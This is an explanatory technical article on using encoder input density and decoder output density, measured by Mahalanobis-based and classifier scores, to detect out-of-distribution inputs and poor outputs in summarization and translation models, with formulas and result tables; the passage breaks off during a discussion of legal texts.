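# Encoder input density and decoder output density as warning signals in summarization and translation models

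## What are encoder input density and decoder output density?

An encoder-decoder model is a neural network that reads one text and writes another, such as a summary or translation. Encoder input density measures how typical the input text is of the model's training data, and decoder output density measures the same for the output text. Both use numbers the model already computes, so they add very little computation. A low density on either side is a reason to distrust the output, and a system can use it to withhold a summary or translation.

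These warning signals are needed because a model in use receives texts unlike those it was trained on. Most of the evidence comes from a Google study by Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They gave a summarizer trained on BBC news a story from a different news source, about a man in Kansas City who fled from the police and jumped into a creek. The model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted." The sentence is fluent, so a program that checked only its grammar would have accepted it.

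### One article through the model

Another article from the same outside collection describes a law student in Alberta who left his headlights on all day and came back to find a kind note from a stranger, along with a battery charger and an extension cord. The software first splits the article into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder then represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that update each one with information from the other tokens. (The encoder and decoder are both Transformers, the network design behind most current language models.) Averaging the hidden states from the last layer gives a single list of numbers for the whole article, called the *input embedding*. Its length is the same for any text, and is 512 numbers in the translation model described below.

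The decoder then writes the summary one token at a time. At each step it takes in the tokens written so far and attends to the encoder's hidden states, forming a weighted mixture that gives more weight to the parts of the article that matter for the next word. The decoder's last layer produces a hidden state, from which the model computes a probability for every possible next token. For the headlights article, the decoder wrote one sentence about a Canadian student and a remarkably friendly note. The *output embedding* is the average of the decoder's final-layer hidden states over the tokens of that sentence.

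The output embedding therefore describes more than the words of the summary. If the model wrote the same copyright notice for two unrelated articles, the output embeddings would still differ, because the decoder would have drawn on different encoder states at every step. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), who repeated the Google detection experiments in *AP-OOD*, explicitly write the decoder's states as a function of the encoder's. An oddity in the source can thus affect the output embedding even when the summary is unremarkable. The input embedding, however, is unaffected by what the model writes, because the encoder finishes before the decoder starts.

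To compute an embedding's density, researchers fit a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the embeddings of many training examples. The density is high where the training embeddings are close together and low where there are few of them. Researchers usually report the Mahalanobis distance instead, which is the distance from the Gaussian's centre relative to its spread in each direction. This distance grows as the density falls, so a large distance marks an unusual case.

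### An unfamiliar source and a poor output

Such a score may serve two purposes, which are easily confused. One is to detect that a source text comes from a different collection than the training data. The other is to predict that the model's output is poor. Researchers call a text from a different collection *out-of-distribution* (OOD) and a text from the same collection *in-domain*.

A model is likely to write worse summaries when the input is unlike its training data. Ren and colleagues had crowd workers rate the BBC-trained model's summaries from 1 to 5, and the average fell from about 3.5 on BBC articles to 3.1 on other news and 1.9 on chat conversations. But quality also varies within a dataset. The Kansas City story and the headlights story came from the same unfamiliar collection, and raters gave one summary a 1 and the other a 4.

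A translation model can do well on a whole dataset that is distinguishable from its training data. On one of the encoder-side scores, a random sentence from the test set newstest2014 ranks as more unusual than a random in-domain sentence about 80% of the time, but the translations were probably about as good as those of in-domain sentences. Ren and colleagues report an average of 0.731 on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.674 for in-domain sentences held out of training. On BLEU, an older measure that counts matching word sequences, newstest2014 scored slightly lower, at 39.8 against 41.8.

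Conversely, a familiar text can get a bad summary. For example, a model might summarize a BBC court report in a crisp sentence in BBC style but get the length of the prison term wrong. The article and the summary would both resemble the training data, but the summary would be false. Factual errors of this sort are common in generated text. The average in-domain rating of 3.5 also means that some BBC articles received a weak summary, rated 3 or lower.

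What a system should do depends on which of the two purposes it serves. The most cautious policy, refusing every source that a detector flags as OOD, would have discarded the headlights summary and let the faulty court report through. Ren and colleagues instead propose *selective generation*, in which the system estimates the quality of each output, shows the output if the estimate is high enough, and otherwise abstains. Abstaining may mean hiding the generated text or switching the feature off for that document. The idea comes from classification, where a model may decline to label an uncertain case.

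### How researchers measure success

The obvious alternative to a density score is the model's own confidence. *Perplexity* measures how improbable the output was under the model's own probabilities, averaged over tokens. If the model gave each token it wrote a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2; if each probability was 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Higher perplexity means lower confidence. Perplexity does not compare the output with the training data, so a model may be confident on data far from anything it was trained on.

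The standard measure of detection is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD example has a higher score than a randomly chosen in-domain example. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank in-domain examples above OOD ones.

AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, but a working system has to pick one. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also report *FPR95*, for which lower is better. It is the share of OOD examples that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-domain examples pass.

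Quality prediction needs a different measure, because quality comes in degrees. *Kendall's tau* compares two rankings, here the outputs ranked by a score and by quality. It is the share of output pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. It ranges from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Ties aside, a tau of 0.3 means that the rankings agree on 65% of pairs and disagree on 35%. For comparison, no score that Ren and colleagues tried got above 0.45 on any dataset. Because a high distance or perplexity should go with low quality, they flip the sign of such scores so that a positive tau always means a useful predictor.

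Quality is harder to measure for summaries than for translations. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written *reference* summary, and the style of these references varies between datasets. BBC references in the training data are typically one sentence long, while those for CNN and Daily Mail articles run to several. When the BBC-trained model moved from BBC articles to CNN and Daily Mail articles, its ROUGE-1 score fell by more than half, from 0.474 to 0.226, but the human ratings fell by only about a tenth. Much of the drop in ROUGE-1 therefore probably reflects style. Ren and colleagues rely mainly on human ratings for summaries. Three crowd workers rated each output for informativeness, faithfulness to the article and fluency, and the study used the median of their ratings. This limited the sample to 100 articles from each of four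 datasets.

### From image classifiers to text generation

The distance scores come from work on image classifiers. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed the centre of a network's internal features for each class, then scored a new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre. They treated images far from every centre as likely to be out-of-distribution or adversarial. The method assumes that the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud. Salehi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, see support for this assumption in the finding that classifying images by this distance worked as well as using the network's ordinary output layer, or better.

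*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to language. It used encoder-only Transformers that sorted requests to a dialogue system by the user's intent, such as sending a text message. The task was to spot requests that fitted none of the known intents. The distance did this better than the classifier's own confidence, which Podolskiy and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning (further training on the task at hand), because it packs in-domain requests into dense clusters. One of the remaining errors was a request to read out a friend's text message, which passed as in-domain because it lay so close to the known intent of sending one.

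Both methods relied on class labels, which a collection of articles with summaries doesn't have. Podolskiy and colleagues also described a label-free variant, which measures the distance to the centre of all the in-domain data. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) focused mainly on the lack of labels and named summarization as a task with this problem. They used unlabelled text to estimate one centre and one spread for each layer of an encoder, then combined the resulting distances into a single score. Their models did not generate text.

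Ren and colleagues extended the method to text generation in a paper posted in September 2022 and presented at ICLR in 2023. They had pairs of texts instead of labelled classes, so they fitted one Gaussian to the input embeddings of the training sources and another to the output embeddings of the matching reference texts. The decoder side was more novel, because earlier work had already applied label-free methods to encoders. Other groups soon adopted the approach. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) found that lightweight density scores often detected OOD inputs better than ensembles, which need several models.

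### The two test cases

Nearly all the evidence on the two densities comes from one summarization model and one type of translation model.

The summarizer is the large version of PEGASUS, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) designed for summarization. They pre-trained it on a similar task, in which they removed whole sentences from documents and had the network write them from the remaining text. Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned it on XSum, a dataset of BBC News articles with short summaries, and tested it on five other collections. They call the two news collections *near-OOD* and the other three *far-OOD*. To check this division, they measured how many word sequences each test set shares with the XSum training data.

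| Test set | Contents | Shared word sequences (%) | Mean human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (in-domain) | BBC News articles | 7.3 | 3.49 |
| CNN/DailyMail | News from CNN and the Daily Mail | 6.2 | 3.12 |
| Newsroom | News from 38 publications | 5.3 | not rated |
| Reddit TIFU | Informal personal stories | 2.8 | 2.25 |
| ForumSum | Casual conversations | 2.7 | not rated |
| SAMSum | Casual conversations | 1.2 | 1.88 |

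The gap between Newsroom and Reddit TIFU bears out the division into near and far.

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a Transformer-base, a standard model of modest size, on English-French data from WMT15, a 2015 workshop on machine translation. They used C4, a web corpus from Google's T5 project, only as background text for the scores. They tested the model on three WMT sets of news and news discussion (including newstest2014), five domains from the OPUS collection (law, medicine, the Koran, information technology and film subtitles), and MTNT, a set of noisy Reddit comments. These sets differ less from one another than the summarization sets do, since single sentences leave less room for variation, and Ren and colleagues do not classify them as near to or far from the training data.

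The direction of translation is uncertain. The paper specifies only English-French. Ren, Liu and colleagues list French as the source and English as the output in their ICLR talk slides, but Hofmann and colleagues describe their own version of the task as English to French.

Hofmann and colleagues used the same type of summarizer and trained a new Transformer-base. They left out ForumSum, because the dataset has since been retracted, and did not test on MTNT. The ForumSum and MTNT results therefore come only from the Google study.

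## How is each score computed?

The procedure of Ren and colleagues has a fitting stage, which runs once on thousands of texts, and a scoring stage, which runs for every new text. Neither stage changes the model.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Write $h_i$ for the encoder states of a source text with $L$ tokens and $g_i$ for the decoder states of an output with $T$ tokens, each a list of $d$ numbers. The input embedding $z$ and the output embedding $w$ are then

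$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i \qquad\qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i$$

Every token has the same weight, and the average keeps no record of which token contributed what. (Hofmann and colleagues later replaced it with attention pooling, in which the detector learns how much weight to give each token.)

Fitting a Gaussian to $N$ embeddings takes two more averages. One is the mean embedding $\mu$. The other is the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns:

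$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i \qquad\qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^T$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each of the $d$ numbers, and the other entries record how far each pair of numbers rises and falls together. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new embedding is then

$$\mathrm{MD}(z;\mu,\Sigma) = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

If the embedding were a single number, the MD would be the squared number of standard deviations from the mean, so a value two standard deviations away would have an MD of 4. With more numbers, the inverse covariance also corrects for correlation. Suppose two numbers each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the MD is about 1.1 for (1, 1) and 10 for (1, −1), because the two numbers usually have the same sign.

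The MD can also be written as a sum with one term per direction, after rotating the axes so that the $d$ directions are uncorrelated. Each term is the squared displacement along that direction divided by the variance there. A small displacement in a direction where the training embeddings hardly vary can therefore add more to the MD than a large one where they vary a lot.

The formula measures unusualness well only if the embeddings are roughly Gaussian, which they may not be. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the length of the feature vectors varied strongly in some image classifiers, which they take as a sign that the Gaussian assumption is severely violated. Rescaling every vector to the same length before fitting improved the distance consistently across 44 models. Ren and colleagues' formulas do not rescale the averaged states, so a text could get a high MD partly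 because its embedding is long. Müller and Hein ran their tests on images, so whether rescaling would help on summaries and translations is an open question.

### Why subtract a background?

Because the MD sums over hundreds of directions, it can also miss a text that is unusual in only a few of them, and this would be true even if the embeddings were perfectly Gaussian. Each direction would then add 1 on average to the MD of an in-domain text. In the translation model, where $d$ is 512, in-domain texts would average 512, with a standard deviation of about 32. If a text were ordinary in 511 directions and three standard deviations out in the remaining one, that direction would add 9 instead of the usual 1. The extra 8 is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the total. Near-OOD texts are likely to follow this pattern, because they share most of their features with the training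 data.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) showed the problem in an image classifier in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, a separate paper with the same first author as the Google study of summarization and translation. The classifier had learned CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten other categories. The OOD images were noticeably farther out only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two collections had about the same average distance in all the other directions, which were so numerous that they made up a large part of the total. The AUROC was 74.98%.

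Their remedy was the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), which takes the distance to each category's Gaussian and subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian fitted to the whole training set, ignoring category labels. The two Gaussians are nearly the same in directions unrelated to the categories, so the contributions from those directions cancel, while those from directions that distinguish the categories remain. On the CIFAR task, the subtraction brought the contributions of the uninformative directions close to zero and raised the AUROC to 81.08%. Discarding directions worked almost as well, peaking at 79.72% when the 76 directions of largest variance were kept, but it requires choosing a cut-off, and a poor choice reduces accuracy.

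In the same paper, Ren, Fort and colleagues isolated the mechanism by simulating points with 1,024 dimensions, of which only the first carried information. In that dimension, the two in-domain classes had their centres at −1 and 1 and the OOD points at −3 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first dimension alone is enough to tell the groups apart, since the OOD centres are eight standard deviations from the nearest in-domain centre, but the MD reached an AUROC of only 83.13%. That gap adds 64 to the distance, while the random variation summed over 1,024 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 45, so the two groups overlap. Subtracting the background raised the AUROC to 100%.

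*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also reports that the plain distance does poorly on near-OOD image tests, and it treats RMD as a variant designed for them.

RMD does not always improve on MD. Ren, Fort and colleagues also tested BERT, a Transformer encoder, on requests to a dialogue system. Before fine-tuning, RMD raised the AUROC from MD's 75.48% to 91.98%. After they fine-tuned BERT to classify the requests, MD reached 97.92% and RMD 97.62%. They suggest that fine-tuning with labels removes most of the uninformative features, leaving little for the subtraction to correct. On a task with bacterial DNA sequences, RMD kept a large lead even after fine-tuning (72.04% against 55.87%). The Google summarizer is also fine-tuned, but it was trained to write summaries, without category labels, so neither result establishes how much the subtraction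 should help there.

### From categories to pairs of texts

Summaries and translations have no category labels, so the training set can provide only a single Gaussian fitted to all of it. The 2021 method used such a Gaussian as the background. Using it as the in-domain Gaussian too would make every score zero. The distance to this single Gaussian is also not a safe detector on its own, since its AUROC on the CIFAR-100 task was 52.88%, close to guessing.

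Ren and colleagues therefore kept the single Gaussian for the in-domain data and fitted a background Gaussian to web text broad enough to represent all domains. They did this separately for inputs and outputs, giving four Gaussians for each task.

| Gaussian | Summarization (10,000 examples each) | Translation (100,000 examples each) |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain input | BBC articles from XSum | Source sentences from WMT15 |
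| Background input | Web documents from C4 | Source sentences from ParaCrawl |
| In-domain output | Human-written summaries of XSum articles | Human translations in WMT15 |
| Background output | The model's own summaries of C4 documents | The model's own translations of ParaCrawl sentences |

ParaCrawl is a large collection of English-French sentence pairs from the web. Ren and colleagues chose it because the translation model works on single sentences, whereas the summarizer takes whole documents.

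Write $\mu^z, \Sigma^z$ for the in-domain input Gaussian and $\mu_0^z, \Sigma_0^z$ for its background. On the output side, write $\mu^w, \Sigma^w$ for the in-domain Gaussian and $\mu_\delta^w, \Sigma_\delta^w$ for the background, where the $\delta$ marks decoded text. The four distance scores are

$$\mathrm{MD}_{\text{input}}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z;\mu^z,\Sigma^z)$$

$$\mathrm{MD}_{\text{output}}(w) = \mathrm{MD}(w;\mu^w,\Sigma^w)$$

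$$\mathrm{RMD}_{\text{input}}(z) = \mathrm{MD}_{\text{input}}(z) - \mathrm{MD}(z;\mu_0^z,\Sigma_0^z)$$

$$\mathrm{RMD}_{\text{output}}(w) = \mathrm{MD}_{\text{output}}(w) - \mathrm{MD}(w;\mu_\delta^w,\Sigma_\delta^w)$$

For a new document, the system computes $z$ and $w$ and evaluates each under its own pair of Gaussians. The input scores are available before the model generates any output.

The number of fitting examples matters because the covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate when $d$ is 512. With fewer examples than dimensions, the matrix would have no inverse. Both of the study's sample sizes are well above 512.

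The argument for subtraction is somewhat weaker when the background data come from outside the training set. In the 2021 simulation, the uninformative directions cancelled because both Gaussians came from the same data. BBC articles and web pages may have different variances even along directions unrelated to whether a text is OOD. If the web pages have twice the variance of the BBC articles along such a direction, and the means coincide, the subtraction removes only half of that direction's contribution and leaves the rest in the score as noise.

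A background can also be too close to the training data. Podolskiy and colleagues tested several detectors on dialogue requests, including an older likelihood ratio between two language models. One model was trained on in-domain requests, and the other, the background model, on the same requests with random noise added. They warn that such a method can be hard to apply because the background model may learn the meaning of the requests despite the noise. The comparison then cancels some of the signal it should preserve. Using unrelated web text as the background avoids this problem but leaves the cancellation imperfect.

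### Reference outputs and decoded outputs

The input score uses only texts from people or the web, all processed by the same encoder. For the output score, the in-domain Gaussian comes from reference outputs written by people, while the background Gaussian comes from decoded outputs generated by the model.

To get decoder states for a reference summary, one normally gives the encoder the article and feeds the decoder the human summary token by token, regardless of which tokens the model would have chosen. A C4 document has no human summary, so the model generates one, and the researchers average the decoder states computed during generation. The model also generates the output for each new test case, whether the article comes from the BBC or elsewhere.

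Ren and colleagues give two reasons for using the model's decoded outputs as the background. First, this requires no paired data, so any web documents will do. Second, they expect the model's outputs on unfamiliar text to have more defects than human references, which would increase the contrast with the in-domain Gaussian. The first reason applies mainly to summarization, since ParaCrawl already pairs its sentences with translations that the researchers could have used for the translation model.

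The output RMD therefore mixes two comparisons: BBC news against web pages, and human writing against the model's own. It is low when the decoder's states resemble those for human-written BBC summaries, and high when they resemble those for the model's own outputs for web pages. The input RMD does not include the comparison between human and model writing.

A simplified example shows how the second part affects the scores. In it, a single direction separates human from machine writing, with references centred at 0, the model's web summaries centred at 1, and a variance of 1 for both. A typical decoded summary is at 1, whatever its subject, so its RMD along this direction is 1 − 0 = 1. A decoded summary that reads like a human reference is at 0 and gets 0 − 1 = −1. One that keeps repeating the same phrase might be at 2 and get 4 − 1 = 3.

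The typical increase of 1 doesn't affect the ranking between domains, because the in-domain test outputs are also decoded and so have the same increase as the OOD ones. A high AUROC for output RMD therefore can't come simply from telling human text from machine text. But the spread between −1 and 3 does affect the ranking, and it depends on how well the model wrote, not on where the article came from. A garbled summary of a BBC article would move towards the OOD end, and a polished summary of a chat conversation towards the in-domain end.

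For a system that wants to know only whether a document is unfamiliar, this is contamination. For one that wants to catch bad outputs, it may be an advantage. Ren and colleagues' expectation about defects is plausible, but the design does not test it, because the domain and the writer change together between the two output Gaussians. A direct test would fit the in-domain output Gaussian a second time, on the model's own summaries of the same BBC training articles, and compare the two versions. (Hofmann and colleagues describe their output states as those the decoder generates from the encoder's states, with no reference text in the formula, so their output distance may lack the human-machine contrast altogether.)

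The plain output MD has part of the same asymmetry, since it measures how far a decoded text is from human-written ones. It has no machine-written background to offset that distance.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and two-dimensional embeddings to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the summarizer receives an unusual document, such as a chat transcript, and writes an ordinary news sentence about it.

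On the input side, let the in-domain Gaussian have mean (0, 0), with variance 1 in the first dimension, 0.25 in the second, and no correlation. Let the background have mean (2, 0) and variance 4 in both dimensions. The document's input embedding is (2, 1). Its distances are

$$\mathrm{MD}_{\text{input}} = \frac{2^2}{1} + \frac{1^2}{0.25} = 8 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MD}_{\text{background}} = \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{1^2}{4} = 0.25$$

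and the input RMD is 8 − 0.25 = 7.75. The two dimensions contribute equally to the 8, although the displacement in the second is only half as large, because in-domain texts vary less there. The document is far from the in-domain centre and close to the background centre.

On the output side, let the in-domain Gaussian have mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in both dimensions, and the background mean (1, 1) and variance 2 in both. The summary's output embedding is (0.5, 0):

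$$\mathrm{MD}_{\text{output}} = \frac{0.5^2}{1} + \frac{0^2}{1} = 0.25 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MD}_{\text{background}} = \frac{(-0.5)^2}{2} + \frac{(-1)^2}{2} = 0.625$$

The output RMD is 0.25 − 0.625 = −0.375. According to Ren and colleagues, a positive score suggests that a text is OOD, and a negative score suggests that it is relatively in-domain. This rule flags the source but not the output.

The source's score of 7.75 and the summary's score of −0.375 can't be compared directly, because they come from different Gaussians in different spaces. Each score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other texts on the same side (input or output).

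### What a score of zero means

The rule about positive and negative scores is only approximate. To see why, start from the logarithm of a Gaussian's density, here multiplied by −2:

$$-2\log p(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) + \log|\Sigma| + d\log 2\pi$$

The determinant $|\Sigma|$ measures how broad the Gaussian is. A broader Gaussian has a lower peak because it spreads the same total probability over more space. For a single Gaussian, the last two terms are the same for every text, so ranking texts from lowest to highest MD also ranks them from highest to lowest density.

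Now compare two Gaussians, the in-domain one with density $p_{\text{in}}$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the background with density $p_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. Subtracting one log density from the other removes the term with $2\pi$ and leaves

$$\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RMD}(z) \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

The left side is a log-likelihood ratio. It is positive when the background explains the embedding better and negative when the in-domain Gaussian does. RMD is twice this ratio plus a constant that the definition of RMD leaves out. The two Gaussians are equally likely where the left side is zero, which is where

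$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

A text is equally likely under the two Gaussians at a relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) of zero only if their covariance determinants are equal. A broad web corpus probably has the larger determinant, which would put the point of equal likelihood above zero. A text could then have a positive RMD and still be more probable under the in-domain Gaussian.

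In the worked example, the input determinants are 16 for the background and 0.25 for the in-domain Gaussian, so the two likelihoods are equal when the RMD is log 64, or about 4.16. The document's score of 7.75 is above this, and the document is about six times as likely under the background as under the in-domain Gaussian. A document at (1, 0.5) would have an MD of 2, a background distance of 0.3125 and an RMD of about 1.69. The sign rule would classify it as OOD, although it is more than three times as likely under the in-domain Gaussian as under the background. On the output side, the likelihoods are equal at log 4, or about 1.39, so the summary's score of −0.375 is in-domain by both the sign rule and the likelihood comparison.

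The gap between zero and the RMD at which the two Gaussians are equally likely grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose the background has the same mean as the in-domain Gaussian and twice its variance in each of 512 directions. The likelihoods are then equal at an RMD of 512 × log 2, or about 355. A typical in-domain text would have an MD of 512 and a background distance of 256, so its RMD would be 256, and the sign rule would flag every ordinary text. This is an extreme case, because real Gaussians have different means, which lowers the in-domain scores. It is still a good reason not to hard-code zero as a system's threshold.

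The missing constant doesn't affect the comparisons in the study. It is the same for every text on a given side, so adding it would leave the order of the scores unchanged, and with it the AUROC and Kendall's tau. The constant matters only for choosing a cut-off, which should be based on the scores of held-out in-domain texts.

### The binary logits score

With in-domain and background embeddings both at hand, one can also skip the Gaussians and train a classifier to separate the two groups. Ren and colleagues use logistic regression, which learns one coefficient for each of the $d$ numbers and a constant. On the input side the score is

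$$\text{logit}(z) = \beta^T z + \beta_0$$

The output score uses the same formula, with $w$ in place of $z$ and its own coefficients. The logit is the log-odds that the embedding belongs to the background, so a higher score again means more OOD. Ren and colleagues describe the output classifier's features only as decoded output embeddings. If that description also covers the in-domain training class, the classifier lacks output RMD's contrast between human and machine writing.

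The score is the classifier's logit rather than the probability it would normally report, following earlier studies of classifiers. Both give the same ranking in principle, because the probability always rises with the logit, but rounding can make very confident probabilities identical. For example, double-precision arithmetic rounds the probabilities for logits of 40 and 50 to exactly 1.

Logistic regression and RMD are closely related. If the two groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared terms in the two distances are identical, and the subtraction removes them:

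$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = 2(\mu_0-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu \;-\; \mu_0^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_0$$

The remaining expression is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$ plus a constant, the same form as the logit. Equal covariances also have equal determinants, so the missing constant is zero. If the two groups are also the same size, the log odds are exactly half the RMD. The fitted numbers may still differ somewhat, because logistic regression fits the coefficients that best separate the examples, without assuming that either group is Gaussian.

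Ren and colleagues estimate a separate covariance for each group, so the squared terms do not cancel and RMD can produce curved boundaries, whereas logistic regression produces only flat ones. For example, suppose the embedding is a single number $x$, with mean 0 and variance 1 for in-domain texts, and mean 0 and variance 4 for background texts. No single cut-off on $x$ separates the two groups well, because the background texts spread further in both directions. But the RMD is $x^2 - x^2/4 = 0.75x^2$, which rises on both sides of 0.

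The curvature also affects how the scores treat a text that resembles neither group. Suppose the in-domain Gaussian still has mean 0 and variance 1, and the background has mean 2 and the same variance. An embedding at −10 is then ten standard deviations from the in-domain mean and twelve from the background mean. Its MD is 100 and its distance to the background is 144, so its RMD is −44 and the corresponding logit is −22. Both scores rank this text as more in-domain than a typical one at 0, whose RMD is −4. If the background has variance 4 instead, the distance to it falls to 36 and the RMD rises to 64, well above the typical text's −1. RMD can therefore detect this outlier when the background is wider, but a linear score must keep falling as the embedding moves away from the background on the in-domain side.

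## Which side flagged domain shift better in the first comparison?

Neither side was better in both tasks. Ren and colleagues concluded from the AUROCs in their 2022–23 study that output scores detect unfamiliar text better in summarization and input scores do so in translation. The summarization result is clear for news from other publishers, at least with the two distance scores. The translation result is much less certain, because the input side's lead is small and depends on which score and background text are used.

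### Summarization

These are the AUROCs for the summarizer trained on BBC articles:

| Test set | MD, input | MD, output | RMD, input | RMD, output | Binary logits, input | Binary logits, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.651 | 0.944 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| Newsroom | 0.799 | 0.933 | 0.930 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.982 |
| Reddit TIFU | 0.974 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
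| ForumSum | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| SAMSum | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The three far-OOD sets are too easy to show which side is better. With RMD, both sides reach at least 0.993 on Reddit stories and conversations.

The news sets are harder. On CNN/DailyMail, RMD has an AUROC of 0.958 on the output side and 0.828 on the input side. In 1,000 random pairs, each with one BBC article and one CNN or Daily Mail article, the output score would misorder about 42 and the input score about 172. The gap on Newsroom is smaller, with 0.962 for output and 0.930 for input. Ren and colleagues suspect that the output side does better because poor summaries look very different from human-written references.

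The background text does not cause this lead. With plain MD, which uses no background, the gap on CNN/DailyMail is even larger, with an AUROC of 0.944 for the output and 0.651 for the input. Subtracting the background narrows the gap because it raises the input AUROC by 0.177 and the output AUROC by only 0.014.

With binary logits, the input side leads on CNN/DailyMail (0.997 against 0.989), but the output side still leads on Newsroom. A fourth score, which makes no Gaussian assumption, rescales all embeddings to the same length and measures how far each one is from its 1,000th nearest neighbour among the training embeddings. With this score, the input side again leads on CNN/DailyMail (0.887 against 0.860) and the output side on Newsroom (0.791 against 0.743). The output side therefore leads on Newsroom with all four scores, but on CNN/DailyMail only with MD and RMD.

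The 0.997 also means that the input embeddings contain enough information for the classifier to recognize CNN and Daily Mail articles almost perfectly, even without examples labelled as such. The low input distances on this set therefore come from a weakness in the distance scores rather than in the encoder.

### Telling near from far

Binary logits have a higher AUROC than RMD on both news sets, on both the input and output sides, but they are worse at showing how far a text is from the training data. Ren and colleagues plotted the distribution of each score over all the summarization sets. The RMD scores of the two news sets lie between those of the BBC articles and the far-OOD sets, while the binary logit scores of the near and far sets largely overlap.

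AUROC does not capture this difference, because it compares each OOD set only with the BBC articles. A score that gave every OOD text the same high value would reach 1.0 on all five sets. But a developer might want a system to summarize news from other publishers and refuse chat transcripts, which would require a graded score. Ren and colleagues suggest RMD for this reason when a system has to choose which outputs to show.

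The overlap probably arises because the classifier learns to separate BBC articles from web pages. It may therefore rely on features peculiar to the BBC, such as house style, which CNN articles and chats both lack. Ren and colleagues show the overlap only in plots. An AUROC between the near and far sets would have measured it directly.

### Translation

The translation model's AUROCs are:

| Test set | MD, input | MD, output | RMD, input | RMD, output | Binary logits, input | Binary logits, output |
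|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| newstest2014 | 0.534 | 0.609 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.864 | 0.822 |
| newsdiscussdev2015 | 0.671 | 0.733 | 0.866 | 0.858 | 0.904 | 0.860 |
| newsdiscusstest2015 | 0.670 | 0.739 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.904 | 0.865 |
| Law | 0.511 | 0.482 | 0.389 | 0.355 | 0.485 | 0.507 |
| Medicine | 0.704 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.813 | 0.783 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.838 | 0.957 | 0.939 | 0.963 | 0.942 |
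| IT | 0.828 | 0.900 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.928 | 0.890 |
| Subtitles | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| MTNT | 0.668 | 0.794 | 0.943 | 0.922 | 0.963 | 0.931 |

With RMD, the input side leads on eight of the nine sets, but only by 0.002 to 0.034. Its largest lead is on the legal texts, where both sides do worse than chance. On the other seven sets where it leads, the margin is at most 0.021. The output side is slightly ahead on the medical texts.

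Differences this small may be partly noise, and Ren and colleagues report no error margins for these figures. If each test set had 1,000 sentences, as in their measurements of translation quality, an AUROC near 0.86 would have a standard error of about 0.008. The error in the difference between the two sides is probably smaller, because both score the same sentences. A run of small leads in the same direction is less likely to be chance than any single lead, but the nine comparisons are not independent, since they share a model, fitted Gaussians and in-domain test sentences.

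With plain MD, the output side leads instead on eight of the nine sets, by 0.035 to 0.126. These gaps are mostly much larger than the input side's leads with RMD. The order changes because the input side gains more from RMD's subtraction. Without the legal texts, the average input AUROC rises from 0.714 with MD to 0.899 with RMD, while the output average rises from 0.792 to 0.890.

With binary logits, the input side again leads on eight of nine sets, by 0.021 to 0.044. The claim that input scores are better for translation therefore holds for only two of the three scores, the ones that use background text.

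### Why do the legal texts look familiar?

An AUROC of 0.389 means that a random in-domain sentence scores as more unusual than a random legal sentence about 61% of the time. The output side's AUROC of 0.355 is even further below chance.

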